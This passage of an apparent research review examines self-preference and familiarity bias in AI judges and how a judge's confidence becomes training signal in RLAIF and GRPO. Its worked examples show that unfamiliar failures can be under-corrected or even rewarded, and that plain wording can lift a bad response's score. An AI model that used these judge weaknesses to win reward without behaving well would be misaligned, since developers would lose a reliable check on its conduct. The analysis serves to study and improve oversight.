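Perplexities for GPT-4 were unavailable, so the explanation remains untested on the judge with the largest bias. Among the other judges, oasst-pythia-12b favoured predictable text more than people did, and its own text was more predictable to it, yet its self-preference was slightly negative. A preference for familiar text may therefore exist without producing self-preference.

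### A baseline for questions the judge gets wrong

A judge may also choose its own worse answer because it cannot tell which answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but those answers were often better, so much of the self-preference was justified. Judges still favoured their own answers when those were worse, particularly on questions where they performed poorly.

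Roytburg and colleagues, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a baseline to separate poor judgement from favouritism. It works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's, according to an answer key or, for open-ended tasks, other AI judges.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that also did worse than the reference on this question, and record the probability that the judge votes for that. If several models qualify, use the average.
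4. Subtract the second probability from the first. The question is equally hard both times, but only the first comparison includes the judge's own work.
5. Average the differences over all such questions, and use a paired t-test to check whether the average is above zero.

The table shows four of the results, with the third column calculated from the other two.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
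|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU exam questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU exam questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 42.4% | 39.3% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, but the measured self-preference shrank by 89.6% on average. Both can be true because a small effect can still be significant when there are enough questions, as with Llama's three points on translation, from 690 questions.

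The remaining self-preference was often larger in bigger models. On MMLU, the difference rose steadily across the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter model. The largest model made fewer mistakes, so its figure is based on only 50 questions.

Roytburg and colleagues also measured how confident judges were in their preferences, using the entropy of each judge's votes, which is highest when the probability of choosing either answer is near 50%. On questions a judge had answered badly, its average entropy when grading its own answer correlated at 0.85 with its entropy when grading another model's. Judges that were unsure about their own wrong answers were generally unsure about other models' wrong answers too. Where favouritism remained, it changed which answer the judge leaned towards more than how sure the judge was.

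Subtracting this baseline isolates the extra credit a judge gives its own text over similar text from other models, which was small on average but substantial for a few judges. A judge may still prefer familiar text in general. If it favours any fluent and predictable answer, the substitute answer benefits too, and the subtraction cancels the benefit.

### Same-family preference and token likelihood

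*Who Judges Matters* examines text that is familiar to a judge but not its own. Judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 judgements comparing responses to 194 prompts. No judge graded its own responses, but some came from other models in its family.

The study measured favouritism by keeping the responses fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's responses received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi's responses, 8.4 for Gemma's and 3.4 for Llama's. Measuring only how much each judge preferred its own family's responses would have mixed favouritism with quality. By that measure, Qwen's bias was 16 points and Yi's was almost zero, but Qwen's responses were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, so an unbiased judge would also have preferred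 Qwen's.

The researchers then measured the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every response. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for responses from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other responses, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. In a regression that controlled for quality, style and length, belonging to the judge's family multiplied a response's odds of winning by about 1.35. Adding token likelihood to the regression reduced this multiplier to about 1.12. The underlying coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

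This suggests that much of the family effect is associated with familiarity, but it does not show that familiarity causes 61% of it. Training may have taught a judge both to write and to value a certain kind of answer, in which case the likelihood and the score would rise together without either affecting the other. Adding a variable to this type of regression can also change the other coefficients, even if that variable explains none of the effect.

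### Judges that mark down their own text

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that many models favour other models' replies over their own. This suggests that predictability does not always raise scores, since a model's own replies should be predictable to it. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score replies from 20 other models to 100 requests, and kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. Each model then judged pairs containing its own reply, in both orders. For a baseline, it also judged equally matched pairs written by other models.

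Eight models favoured their own replies, nine favoured the other reply, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own reply in both orders 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Yang and colleagues did not measure perplexity, and they relied on two AI judges to decide which replies were of equal quality. Still, if the models simply preferred predictable text, fewer of them would have favoured the other reply.

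A comparison with human ratings also found bias in both directions. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human scores for 5,364 responses from nine models and estimated how much higher a judge scored its own responses than other models' responses with the same human score. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses and those of related models, but Llama 3 8B underrated its own, mainly on faithfulness to the source text.

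The same model can favour its own output on one task and mark it down on another. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. It divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate for unrelated models' failed outputs. On code, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had marked itself down in Yang's chat comparisons. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but it compares rare errors, since 97% of GPT-5's judgements of code were accurate.

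Pombal and colleagues also tested the perplexity explanation on nine open models. They sorted outputs into quarters by how predictable each judge found them and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. If perplexity fully explained the ratio, it should have been about 1 within each quarter. In the most predictable quarter, it was 1.48 on code and 1.03 on medical conversations. The code result weakens the perplexity explanation but doesn't refute it, because predictability still varies within a quarter and a judge's own outputs may have been the most predictable ones there.

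Judges' guesses about authorship separated the cases better. When the researchers asked judges which outputs were their own, the ratio on code was 1.88 for outputs they recognised and 0.72 for their own outputs that they failed to recognise. Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate, since familiar text is presumably easier to recognise.

It is unclear whether judges that reason before giving a verdict avoid this bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning reduces undeserved self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects when they applied their baseline, including increases in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

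### Changing the content but not the wording

Most of these comparisons mix a model's wording with its ideas. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a response's style and the judge's post-training data both influence self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removes differences in style by having models choose from the same set of sentences. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and nobody wrote a story from them. A simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

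The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. The analysis adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The remaining judges rated their own selections only 0.003 points higher than other models' selections overall, and 0.13 points lower on originality. With all ten judges included, the overall difference was 0.18 points in favour of their own selections, but it was no longer significant when the analysis allowed the bias to differ between judges.

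In this experiment, the judges did not clearly score familiar choices higher when the wording was neutral. Telling them who had made a selection had a larger effect. They gave an average of about 4.9 to selections labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 to those labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

### Changing the wording but not the content

Translation changes the wording of a text while keeping its content roughly fixed. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Seven judges, instructed to ignore the language, compared a right answer with a wrong one, sometimes with one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was also in English, so they leaned towards English answers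 whether or not those answers were right.

Perplexity explained only part of this. For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge fine-tuned for multilingual grading, the perplexity gap had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, so it accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same perplexity gap, the judge favoured an English answer more when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English. Knowing the language of the answers improved predictions of the judge's preference most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

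Zhou and colleagues point out that noise in their perplexity measurements could make language look more important than it is. Two of the judges also did little better than chance when comparing answers in Yoruba and Swahili, so they may prefer English partly because they cannot read the alternative. Even so, this is the clearest evidence here that judges mark down unfamiliar wording when the content is the same.

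### Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar conduct

If judges mark down unfamiliar wording, a new failure's score depends partly on how the model words it. Suppose a model ignores a customer's allergy and confirms the order in a garbled mixture of languages. The judge would probably give this a low score, so training would correct the failure more than the conjecture predicts. If the model instead confirmed the order in one polite, ordinary sentence, the fluent wording would raise the score, and training would correct the failure less than predicted.

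Even the extra correction may train the model to change the wrong thing. Low scores for odd wording train the model to change its wording, and it could then score higher by making the same mistake in plainer language. Good behaviour in unusual wording would also get lower scores.

In the regression in *Who Judges Matters*, an advantage of one standard deviation in token likelihood was associated with about 1.15 times the odds of winning. If that association is causal, a bad response that would get 30% support when both responses are equally predictable would get about 36% if it were two standard deviations more predictable than its competitor, and about 24% if it were two standard deviations less predictable. This rough estimate suggests that wording alone would reverse only fairly close verdicts. Most of the effect would cancel out when both responses come from the same model and have similar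 wording.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of unfamiliar conduct, because it averages over every token. Suppose a judge assigns a 300-token reply a perplexity of 2, the same as text from its own family. If five of those tokens instead describe an action so unexpected that the judge gives each one a probability of one in a thousand, the reply's perplexity rises only to about 2.2, far below the 4 that was typical of ordinary responses from other families. By this measure, a harmless answer in another model's style is much less familiar than a shocking action in the judge's own style.

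None of these studies tested how judges score a new type of bad conduct. The studies of perplexity, model families and translation tested wording, or a mixture of wording and content. Any failures they included were mostly familiar, such as wrong answers, code that failed a test and missed instructions. The story-ingredient experiment isolated content, but choosing an unusual character or setting is not misconduct.

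A direct test would compare a judge's scores for the same failure described in ordinary and unusual wording, do the same for an acceptable response, and have people confirm that the rewording didn't change the quality. *Who Judges Matters* calls for an experiment that would do part of this by varying predictability while holding quality fixed. Adding new and familiar failures to that experiment would show whether a judge's scores depend on what the model did or only on how the model worded it.

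## How label confidence becomes training signal

A judge's confidence can affect another model only through the labels or scores the judge produces. Developers determine the size of that effect when they choose a loss function, a method for turning probabilities into labels, and an algorithm for turning rewards into updates. These choices belong to the second and third links of the chain, from confidence to label and from label to corrective signal. To isolate these links, the worked example below assumes that the judge hedges on unfamiliar behaviour, although the evidence on the first link only partly supports this.

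### The push from one label

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the margin is m = r(A) − r(B), and the predicted probability that A is better is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 0 gives 50% and a margin of 2 gives 88%. When the label simply names A as the winner, the loss is −log p, as Lambert sets out. When the label is a probability q that A is better, the loss becomes the cross-entropy, which Lee and colleagues used for their soft labels:

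L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The gradient of this loss with respect to the margin shows how hard the label pushes. The slope of log p is 1 − p, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p, so

dL/dm = −q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p − q

The gradient is the predicted preference minus the label. Training moves against the gradient, so the margin grows while the prediction is below the label and shrinks while it is above. It stops where p = q, which happens at

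m = log(q / (1 − q))

The target margin is the log-odds of the label, which is 2.94 for a label of 0.95, 0.41 for 0.60, and zero for 0.50. A hard label of 1 has an infinite target, so training keeps pushing the margin up. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) identifies this as a cause of overfitting. Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

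### A thousand comparisons

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response shows some suspect conduct and the other avoids it, and the label is the probability that the response avoiding it is better. The conduct is familiar to the judge in 950 pairs, which it labels 0.95, and unfamiliar in the other 50, which it labels 0.60.

Suppose a reward model starts by predicting 0.5 for every pair. Each familiar label then contributes 0.45 units of training signal, and each unfamiliar label contributes 0.10. In total, the familiar pairs contribute 427.5 units and the unfamiliar pairs contribute 5. The unfamiliar pairs are 5% of the data but provide about 1.2% of the signal.

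Developers often change the labels before training. They may round them to hard labels, drop those below a cut-off, or clamp them, which means moving any label outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it.

| Treatment | Push per familiar pair | Push per unfamiliar pair | Total from unfamiliar pairs | Share of all signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, unchanged | 0.45 | 0.10 | 5 | 1.2% |
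| Rounded to hard labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 | 5% |
| Dropped below 0.8 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Clamped to 0.40–0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5 | 5% |

Clamping restores the unfamiliar pairs' share of the signal by weakening the familiar pairs. The unfamiliar pairs' total stays at 5, while the overall signal falls from 432.5 to 100. A developer can compensate by training harder on all pairs. The cut-off removes the unfamiliar pairs. Semi-supervised learning uses the same kind of threshold on pseudo-labels.

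These shares describe only the start of training. Once the reward model has learned a margin of 2 on the familiar pairs, each familiar pair contributes a gradient of about 0.07, and the unfamiliar pairs' share of the signal rises to about 7% if their margin is still zero. With enough training and enough capacity to treat the two groups separately, the reward model would reach the targets for both groups, but one pass over the data may not be enough.

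A reward model may also generalise from the familiar pairs. Suppose the new conduct shares some feature with the old, so the model gives the unfamiliar pairs a margin of 2 too. It now predicts 0.88 where the label is 0.60, so the gradient changes sign and each unfamiliar label pulls the margin back down with a strength of 0.28. An underconfident label can therefore undo a correction that would have carried over from familiar cases. Dropping the 50 pairs would leave that correction in place, so a cut-off can sometimes handle a new failure better than an underconfident label does. Dropping them is risky, though, because a reward model with no examples of the new conduct may generalise badly or give it a high default score.

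### From the reward model to the policy

Reinforcement learning then raises the policy's average reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If training reaches the best possible trade-off, the new policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward / β)

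For two responses to the same prompt, the odds of the worse one against the better one fall by a factor of e^(m/β). If β = 1 and the margin m equals the label's log-odds, that factor is q / (1 − q), which is 0.95/0.05 = 19 for the familiar conduct and 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 for the unfamiliar conduct.

If the policy chose between these two responses and initially showed the suspect conduct 10% of the time, it would end up showing that conduct in 0.6% of responses if it was familiar and 6.9% if it was unfamiliar. This is the simplest form of the conjecture's third link, and with these settings training greatly under-corrects the unfamiliar conduct.

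The size of the effect depends heavily on β, the penalty coefficient. If β is 0.1, the factor for the unfamiliar conduct is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the suspect conduct would fall from 10% to about 0.2%. When the penalty is this light, even a small difference in reward can change the policy substantially. The familiar conduct still falls by far more, but the gap matters less when both are rare. Real training also stops well short of the optimum assumed here, and it can only correct conduct that the policy produces during scoring.

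### When a hedge is the right label

The unfamiliar pairs may deserve more signal than they get, depending on whether the judge's 0.60 is calibrated. Suppose the unfamiliar behaviour is confirming an order without checking it against the customer's allergy. Skipping the check could be better when the cart holds only black coffee, because it spares the customer a needless question. The 0.60 label is calibrated if the response that checks is better in 60% of such pairs.

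Now people who know what is in each cart replace the judge and name a winner outright. In 30 of the 50 pairs they choose the response that checks, and in 20 they choose the other response. At the start of training each hard label pushes with a strength of 0.5, so the net push is 30 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 5, the same as from 50 soft labels of 0.60. The two net pushes are equal at any margin, because the gradient is p minus the label and the hard labels average 0.60.

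The hard labels are noisier. If each has an independent 60% chance of favouring the response that checks, the net push from 50 of them varies with a standard deviation of about 3.5. In about 6% of samples, most labels would favour skipping the check, reversing the net push. Soft labels give a net push of 5 every time. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) proves a more general result: graded labels that are right on average give a lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise, than binary labels do.

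The hard labels also contain information that the soft ones lack, because the people knew which carts contained dairy and the judge did not. A reward model that can read the cart could learn this distinction from the people's choices, but not from fifty identical labels of 0.60. Giving the judge's calibrated labels more weight would not supply the missing information.

In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the noise matters. They trained models to recognise sexist posts, using data in which six people had labelled each post. On a random sample of 554 posts, they replaced the majority label with the vote of one randomly chosen annotator, which flipped 17% of the labels. F1 fell by only 1.7 points for a small Llama model and 0.4 for a small Qwen model. Labels with almost no expected signal did more damage. When they trained GPT-4o only on the 665 posts that had split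 the annotators three against three, its F1 fell from 0.724 to 0.653.

A hedged label does more harm when the judge is underconfident. If the response that checks were better in 95% of the unfamiliar pairs, a calibrated judge would label them 0.95 and they would supply 22.5 units of signal. Labelled 0.60, they supply 5 units, a loss of more than three quarters. WildGuard's underconfidence on jailbreaks suggests that this kind of loss occurs.

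Confident errors do even more damage. A label that gives 95% to the wrong response pushes towards it with a strength of 0.45, enough to cancel four and a half correct labels of 0.60. If the judge made this mistake on 10 of the 50 unfamiliar pairs and gave the right answer with 60% confidence on the other 40, the net push would be slightly towards the failure. If the same labels were rounded to hard ones, the 40 correct verdicts would outweigh the 10 wrong ones by four to one. Soft labels can therefore be worse than hard ones when confidence does not track accuracy, though they are preferable when it does.

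### Soft, hard and clamped labels in early RLAIF

Bai and colleagues compared these treatments while developing Constitutional AI. Their judge made 182,831 comparisons of how harmful two responses were. They trained a single reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. For each AI comparison, they picked one of 16 written principles at random, asked the judge which response fitted it better, and used the judge's probabilities as the label. Varying the principle made the reward model's scores more robust.

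When the judge answered directly, soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the judge was well calibrated. Its probabilities matched its accuracy fairly well on test comparisons that they had written. Those comparisons covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in ordinary conversation, so we can't tell from them whether the probabilities were also calibrated on kinds of harm the judge had rarely seen.

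When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it usually stated which response was better, and the probabilities it then gave were close to 0 or 1. Training on these probabilities as labels led the model towards extreme responses. Clamping the labels to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping them to between 40% and 60% helped more, so the researchers used the narrower range for their main results. They describe these gains as qualitative.

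Clamping a label of nearly 1 to 0.60 keeps the gradient pointing in the same direction but initially cuts it to a fifth of its strength. The larger difference comes later, because the gradient stops pushing the rewards apart at a margin of 0.41 instead of continuing indefinitely. Clamping can't recover the uncertainty lost when the judge wrote its verdict, so wrong verdicts and those reached after long, uncertain reasoning still count as much as correct or obvious ones.

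Clamping also changed the balance between the human and AI labels. If the human labels were hard, each gave five times the initial training signal of a clamped AI label. The AI labels made up 57% of the comparisons, but they would have supplied only about 21% of that signal. Even so, the model trained with written reasoning and clamped labels seemed slightly more harmless, and slightly less helpful, than the one trained on soft labels. The human and AI comparisons covered different prompts, so they competed less directly than the familiar and unfamiliar pairs in the invented example. A dataset's share of the initial signal may therefore not predict its effect on the model's behaviour.

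Another way to recover the judge's doubt is to have it reason several times and average the results. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five samples slightly improved accuracy on their test comparisons, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging reduced their judge's agreement with people.

Lee and colleagues' results also show how much noise RLAIF can tolerate on common tasks. Their largest judge agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs, and their smallest on 62.7%. Yet when the small judge was used for training, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. With the large judge, they did so 71% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. On harmlessness, the large judge agreed with human preferences only about 70% of the time, but raters found 88% of the resulting model's responses harmless, compared with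 76% for a model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

When errors are scattered, thousands of weak or partly wrong labels about the same kind of fault add up to a clear training signal. But a new failure type has few labels, and a judge that misunderstands it is likely to make the same mistake each time. Lee and colleagues compared two policies and found that better-aligned labels led to a significantly better policy, though they caution against drawing firm conclusions from only two.

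When measuring agreement on summaries, they kept only pairs on which the human annotator had been highly confident. The 78.0% is therefore weak evidence about agreement on pairs that people found difficult, where a hedge might be the correct label.

### Scores compared within a group

When a judge scores responses one at a time, it hedges by giving a middling score. Reinforcement learning subtracts a baseline from that score, usually an estimate of the average reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the response's probability. If most responses score 8 out of 10, a failure that the judge recognises and scores 2.1 falls 5.9 points short, while a failure it is completely unsure about and scores 5.5 falls 2.5 points short. Training still discourages the second failure, but about 42% as strongly as the first.

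Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced and uses in its models, compares several responses to the same prompt. As Lambert describes it, the advantage of response i is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If a judge compresses its scores on an unfamiliar prompt uniformly, for example by halving the distance between them, the numerator and denominator of each advantage shrink by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change them either. The table shows invented groups of four responses.

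| Group | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two good and two bad responses, familiar prompt | 9, 9, 2, 2 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Two good and two bad responses, unfamiliar prompt | 6, 6, 5, 5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Familiar prompt, with scoring errors | 9.8, 8.3, 2.9, 1.8 | +1.20, +0.76, −0.82, −1.14 |
| Unfamiliar prompt, with the same errors | 6.8, 5.3, 5.9, 4.8 | +1.48, −0.54, +0.27, −1.21 |
| Three familiar failures and one new one | 2, 2, 2, 5.5 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

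The third and fourth rows have the same scoring errors (+0.8, −0.7, +0.9 and −0.2). These errors barely matter on the familiar prompt, but on the unfamiliar prompt they are nearly as large as the real differences between responses, and dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges both. As a result, one good response has a negative advantage and one bad response has a positive one. Normalising corrects for a judge that understates the differences between responses, but it also gives unreliable scores the same total influence as reliable ones.

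Hedging on only some responses in a group doesn't help either. In the last row, all four responses are bad, but three fail in familiar ways and the fourth fails in a way that leaves the judge unsure. The fourth response gets the only positive advantage, and a large one, so training would make its kind of failure more common. This is worse than the under-correction in the original conjecture, and it can happen without the judge being confidently wrong. It happens only when the policy produces no good response to a prompt, which is most likely on hard tasks.

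Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation. Lambert explains that dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, and that a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason. Without it, the advantages in the first two rows are ±3.5 and ±0.5, so the judge's hedging on the unfamiliar prompt would reduce the signal to a seventh of what the familiar prompt produces. A choice developers make for other reasons can therefore determine whether hedging affects the training signal.

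### What recent pipelines do with confidence

Bai's and Lee's methods depended on reading a judge's probabilities directly from its next token. In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert writes that it is now more common for the judge to explain its reasoning and then select an answer. Unless the developer samples several verdicts or asks for a stated probability, this produces a hard label for training, like Shopee's reward of 1 or 0. In the invented example, hard labels would give the unfamiliar pairs their full 5% of the signal.

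Other pipelines base the reward on a rubric. Lambert reproduces an instruction for writing rubrics for science questions. Essential criteria are worth up to 5 points, and common pitfalls lose 1 or 2. The reward measures how many criteria the judge thinks a response meets, weighted by importance. Doubt about one criterion has a limited effect on the total, and a fault that no criterion mentions has no effect.

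Developers still use soft labels where they can count votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes deriving them from the average of several binary votes or from an AI judge's scores. Wang and colleagues cite *VPO* (2026), which uses the number of votes as a soft target in the loss. They also cite *ConfPO* (2025), which instead uses the confidence of the model being trained. It picks out important tokens using that model's token probabilities and updates only those.

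A soft label made from votes has the same limits as the voters. If ten samples from one judge repeat the same misunderstanding, the label will be 1.0, and the loss function will handle it exactly as it would a well-founded verdict.

### Keeping only the confident or easy pairs

Many developers also filter their preference data before training. Much of the research on filtering uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. The loss has the same form as before, but the reward of a response is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

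Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, filtered preference pairs by difficulty. They trained reference models on half of a preference dataset, measured the loss on the other half, and repeated this with different splits. They then ranked every pair by its average loss and trained only on the easier half, starting with the easiest pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B.

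Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs exceeded the model's abilities. Mislabelling was apparently not the only problem. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of another dataset should have helped if most of those labels were wrong, but it did not. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. The share of the data that worked best rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

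A pair involving a new failure type would probably rank as hard under this method, because a model trained on other pairs would have little basis for predicting its label. The filter would then discard the pair, and this loss would be unlikely to show up in scores on a benchmark of general instructions. A developer who tuned the filter by average win rate would see the improvement but not the missing examples of the new failure.

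The same study includes a baseline that tests uniform compression. Gao and colleagues treated every label as correct with a probability of 0.6, which is equivalent to training on soft labels of 0.60. The win rate was 15.2% for Mistral and 17.7% for Llama, almost the same as with hard labels. This fits the analysis of clamping, since weakening all labels equally leaves their relative weights unchanged. The coefficient β may also have contributed. Gao and colleagues used 0.01 in their main experiments, and at that value, fitting even a label of 0.60 would require a far larger change in the odds than one pass of training could produce.

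Wang and colleagues directly tested selection by confidence. They asked GPT-4o to classify 5,536 posts as sexist or not, kept the 30% on which it was most confident, and used DPO to train GPT-4o and two small models on only those posts. Every condition used human labels, so the experiment isolates the effect of choosing which labels to use. The table gives F1 scores. The random subset contained half of the posts for GPT-4o and 30% for the two small models.

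| Training data | GPT-4o | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.724 | 0.522 | 0.524 |
| Most confident 30% | 0.731 | 0.386 | 0.466 |
| Random subset | 0.814 | 0.575 | 0.544 |
| Most reliable 30% | 0.821 | 0.574 | 0.530 |
| All posts | 0.821 | 0.596 | 0.566 |

Training on the confident posts barely changed GPT-4o's performance and made both small models worse than no training. Only 10.8% of the selected posts were sexist, because GPT-4o's near-certain judgements were almost all about harmless ones. Before training, GPT-4o correctly classified 89% of harmless posts but only 55% of sexist ones. The confidence filter therefore removed most of the examples that could have corrected GPT-4o's main weakness, and training on what remained made the models worse at detecting sexist posts. A version trained on all the posts, with extra copies of those on which annotators agreed, correctly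 classified 84% of harmless posts and 81% of sexist ones.

This is the clearest experimental evidence for the third link, though it concerns filtering rather than weak labels. It shows that a confidence filter can leave training with few examples of a particular fault, even when every label it keeps comes from people. The experiment didn't measure unfamiliarity. Sexism is not a new failure type, and GPT-4o's low confidence may have reflected how subjective the category is.

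A formula scored each post's reliability, giving 80% of the weight to agreement among annotators and 20% to the certainty of token predictions. The highest-scoring posts, labelled "most reliable", did no better than random subsets of the same size, and none of the differences was significant in five such comparisons on two datasets. Wang and colleagues cite similar results from large-scale studies of instruction data.

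In a further test on the small models, Wang and colleagues chose the 554 posts where the untrained model most confidently contradicted the human label. F1 was about four points higher than with a random sample. But a random sample with the same proportion of sexist posts did equally well, so the gain came from including more of this neglected category, not from selecting confident mistakes. Adjusting the decision threshold of an untrained model worked slightly better than either, so the gain was partly due to how readily the models answered "sexist".

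A random subset avoids the confidence filter's bias, but it only preserves the proportions already in the data. A random 30% of the thousand hypothetical comparisons would contain about 15 of the 50 unfamiliar pairs, and their labels would still be 0.60.

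## What semi-supervised learning found about confident wrong labels

Researchers used confidence filters before AI judges existed. In semi-supervised learning, they train a classifier on a small labelled dataset and a much larger unlabelled one. A common method is pseudo-labelling, in which the classifier labels the unlabelled data itself and learns from the labels it is most confident in. Most of these experiments use image datasets whose true labels are hidden during training, so researchers can count afterwards how many wrong labels the classifier learned from. Developers can rarely do that with an AI judge's labels. The findings are relevant to the chain's third and fourth links, which concern how labels become a corrective signal and whether uncorrected errors persist.

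### How pseudo-labelling works

The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the few labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict the class of every unlabelled example.
3. Keep the predictions whose confidence is above a threshold, and treat them as true labels.
4. Train on the labelled and pseudo-labelled examples together, then return to step 2.

Newer methods repeat these steps on every batch of data. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, described one of the best known. FixMatch makes two versions of each unlabelled image, one slightly shifted or flipped and one heavily distorted. The first version supplies the label, and the network learns to give the same label to the second. The loss on a batch of n unlabelled images is

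L = (1/n) Σ 1[max(qᵢ) ≥ τ] × (−log pᵢ(ŷᵢ))

Here qᵢ is the network's class probabilities for the lightly changed version of image i, ŷᵢ is the most probable class in qᵢ, and pᵢ(ŷᵢ) is the probability of that class on the distorted version. The bracket equals 1 if the highest probability in qᵢ reaches the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.95, an image that the network calls a cat with 97% confidence when lightly changed and 60% when distorted adds −log 0.60 = 0.51 to the sum. If the 97% were 93%, the image would add nothing.

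FixMatch works very well on standard benchmarks. With 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, it misclassified 5.07% of test images, while a network trained on the labels alone misclassified about 40%. Much of this improvement depends on the heavy distortion. When Sohn and colleagues replaced it with the light version, the network learned from nearly the same image it had just labelled, and its accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, little better than guessing among ten classes.

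They also varied the threshold on one set of 250 labels. The middle columns describe the unlabelled images at the end of training.

| Threshold | Images kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

A stricter threshold makes the kept labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Even at a threshold of 0.99, about one kept label in fifty was wrong. At 0.95, about 3.4% of all the unlabelled images had a wrong label at the end of training that the network assigned with at least 95% confidence. The table does not show whether these errors were concentrated in one class.

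### How a network becomes surer of its mistakes

The gradient from the previous section, prediction minus label, explains why pseudo-labels are poor at correcting confident errors. Suppose a network that only distinguishes cats from dogs is 95% sure that a cat is a dog. The true label would push it towards "cat" with a strength of 0.95. A hard pseudo-label would be "dog", so it would push the network further towards "dog" with a strength of 0.05. A soft pseudo-label that copies the network's own prediction wouldn't push it at all. Neither pseudo-label can correct the error, because neither contains the information that the animal is a cat.

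With true labels, by contrast, confident examples are often the least useful for training. In *LACS* (Choi, 2026), a selection rule skipped the examples on which a classifier was most confident. This cut the number of CIFAR-10 examples used for weight updates by 29%, and accuracy was 89.77%, compared with 89.82% for full training. At the checkpoints Choi inspected, the network had classified all the skipped examples correctly. Pseudo-labelling keeps confident examples because, without true labels, confidence is the best available guide to which predictions are right.

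Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They use the term for what happens when a network trains on its own incorrect predictions and becomes more confident in them and more resistant to later change.

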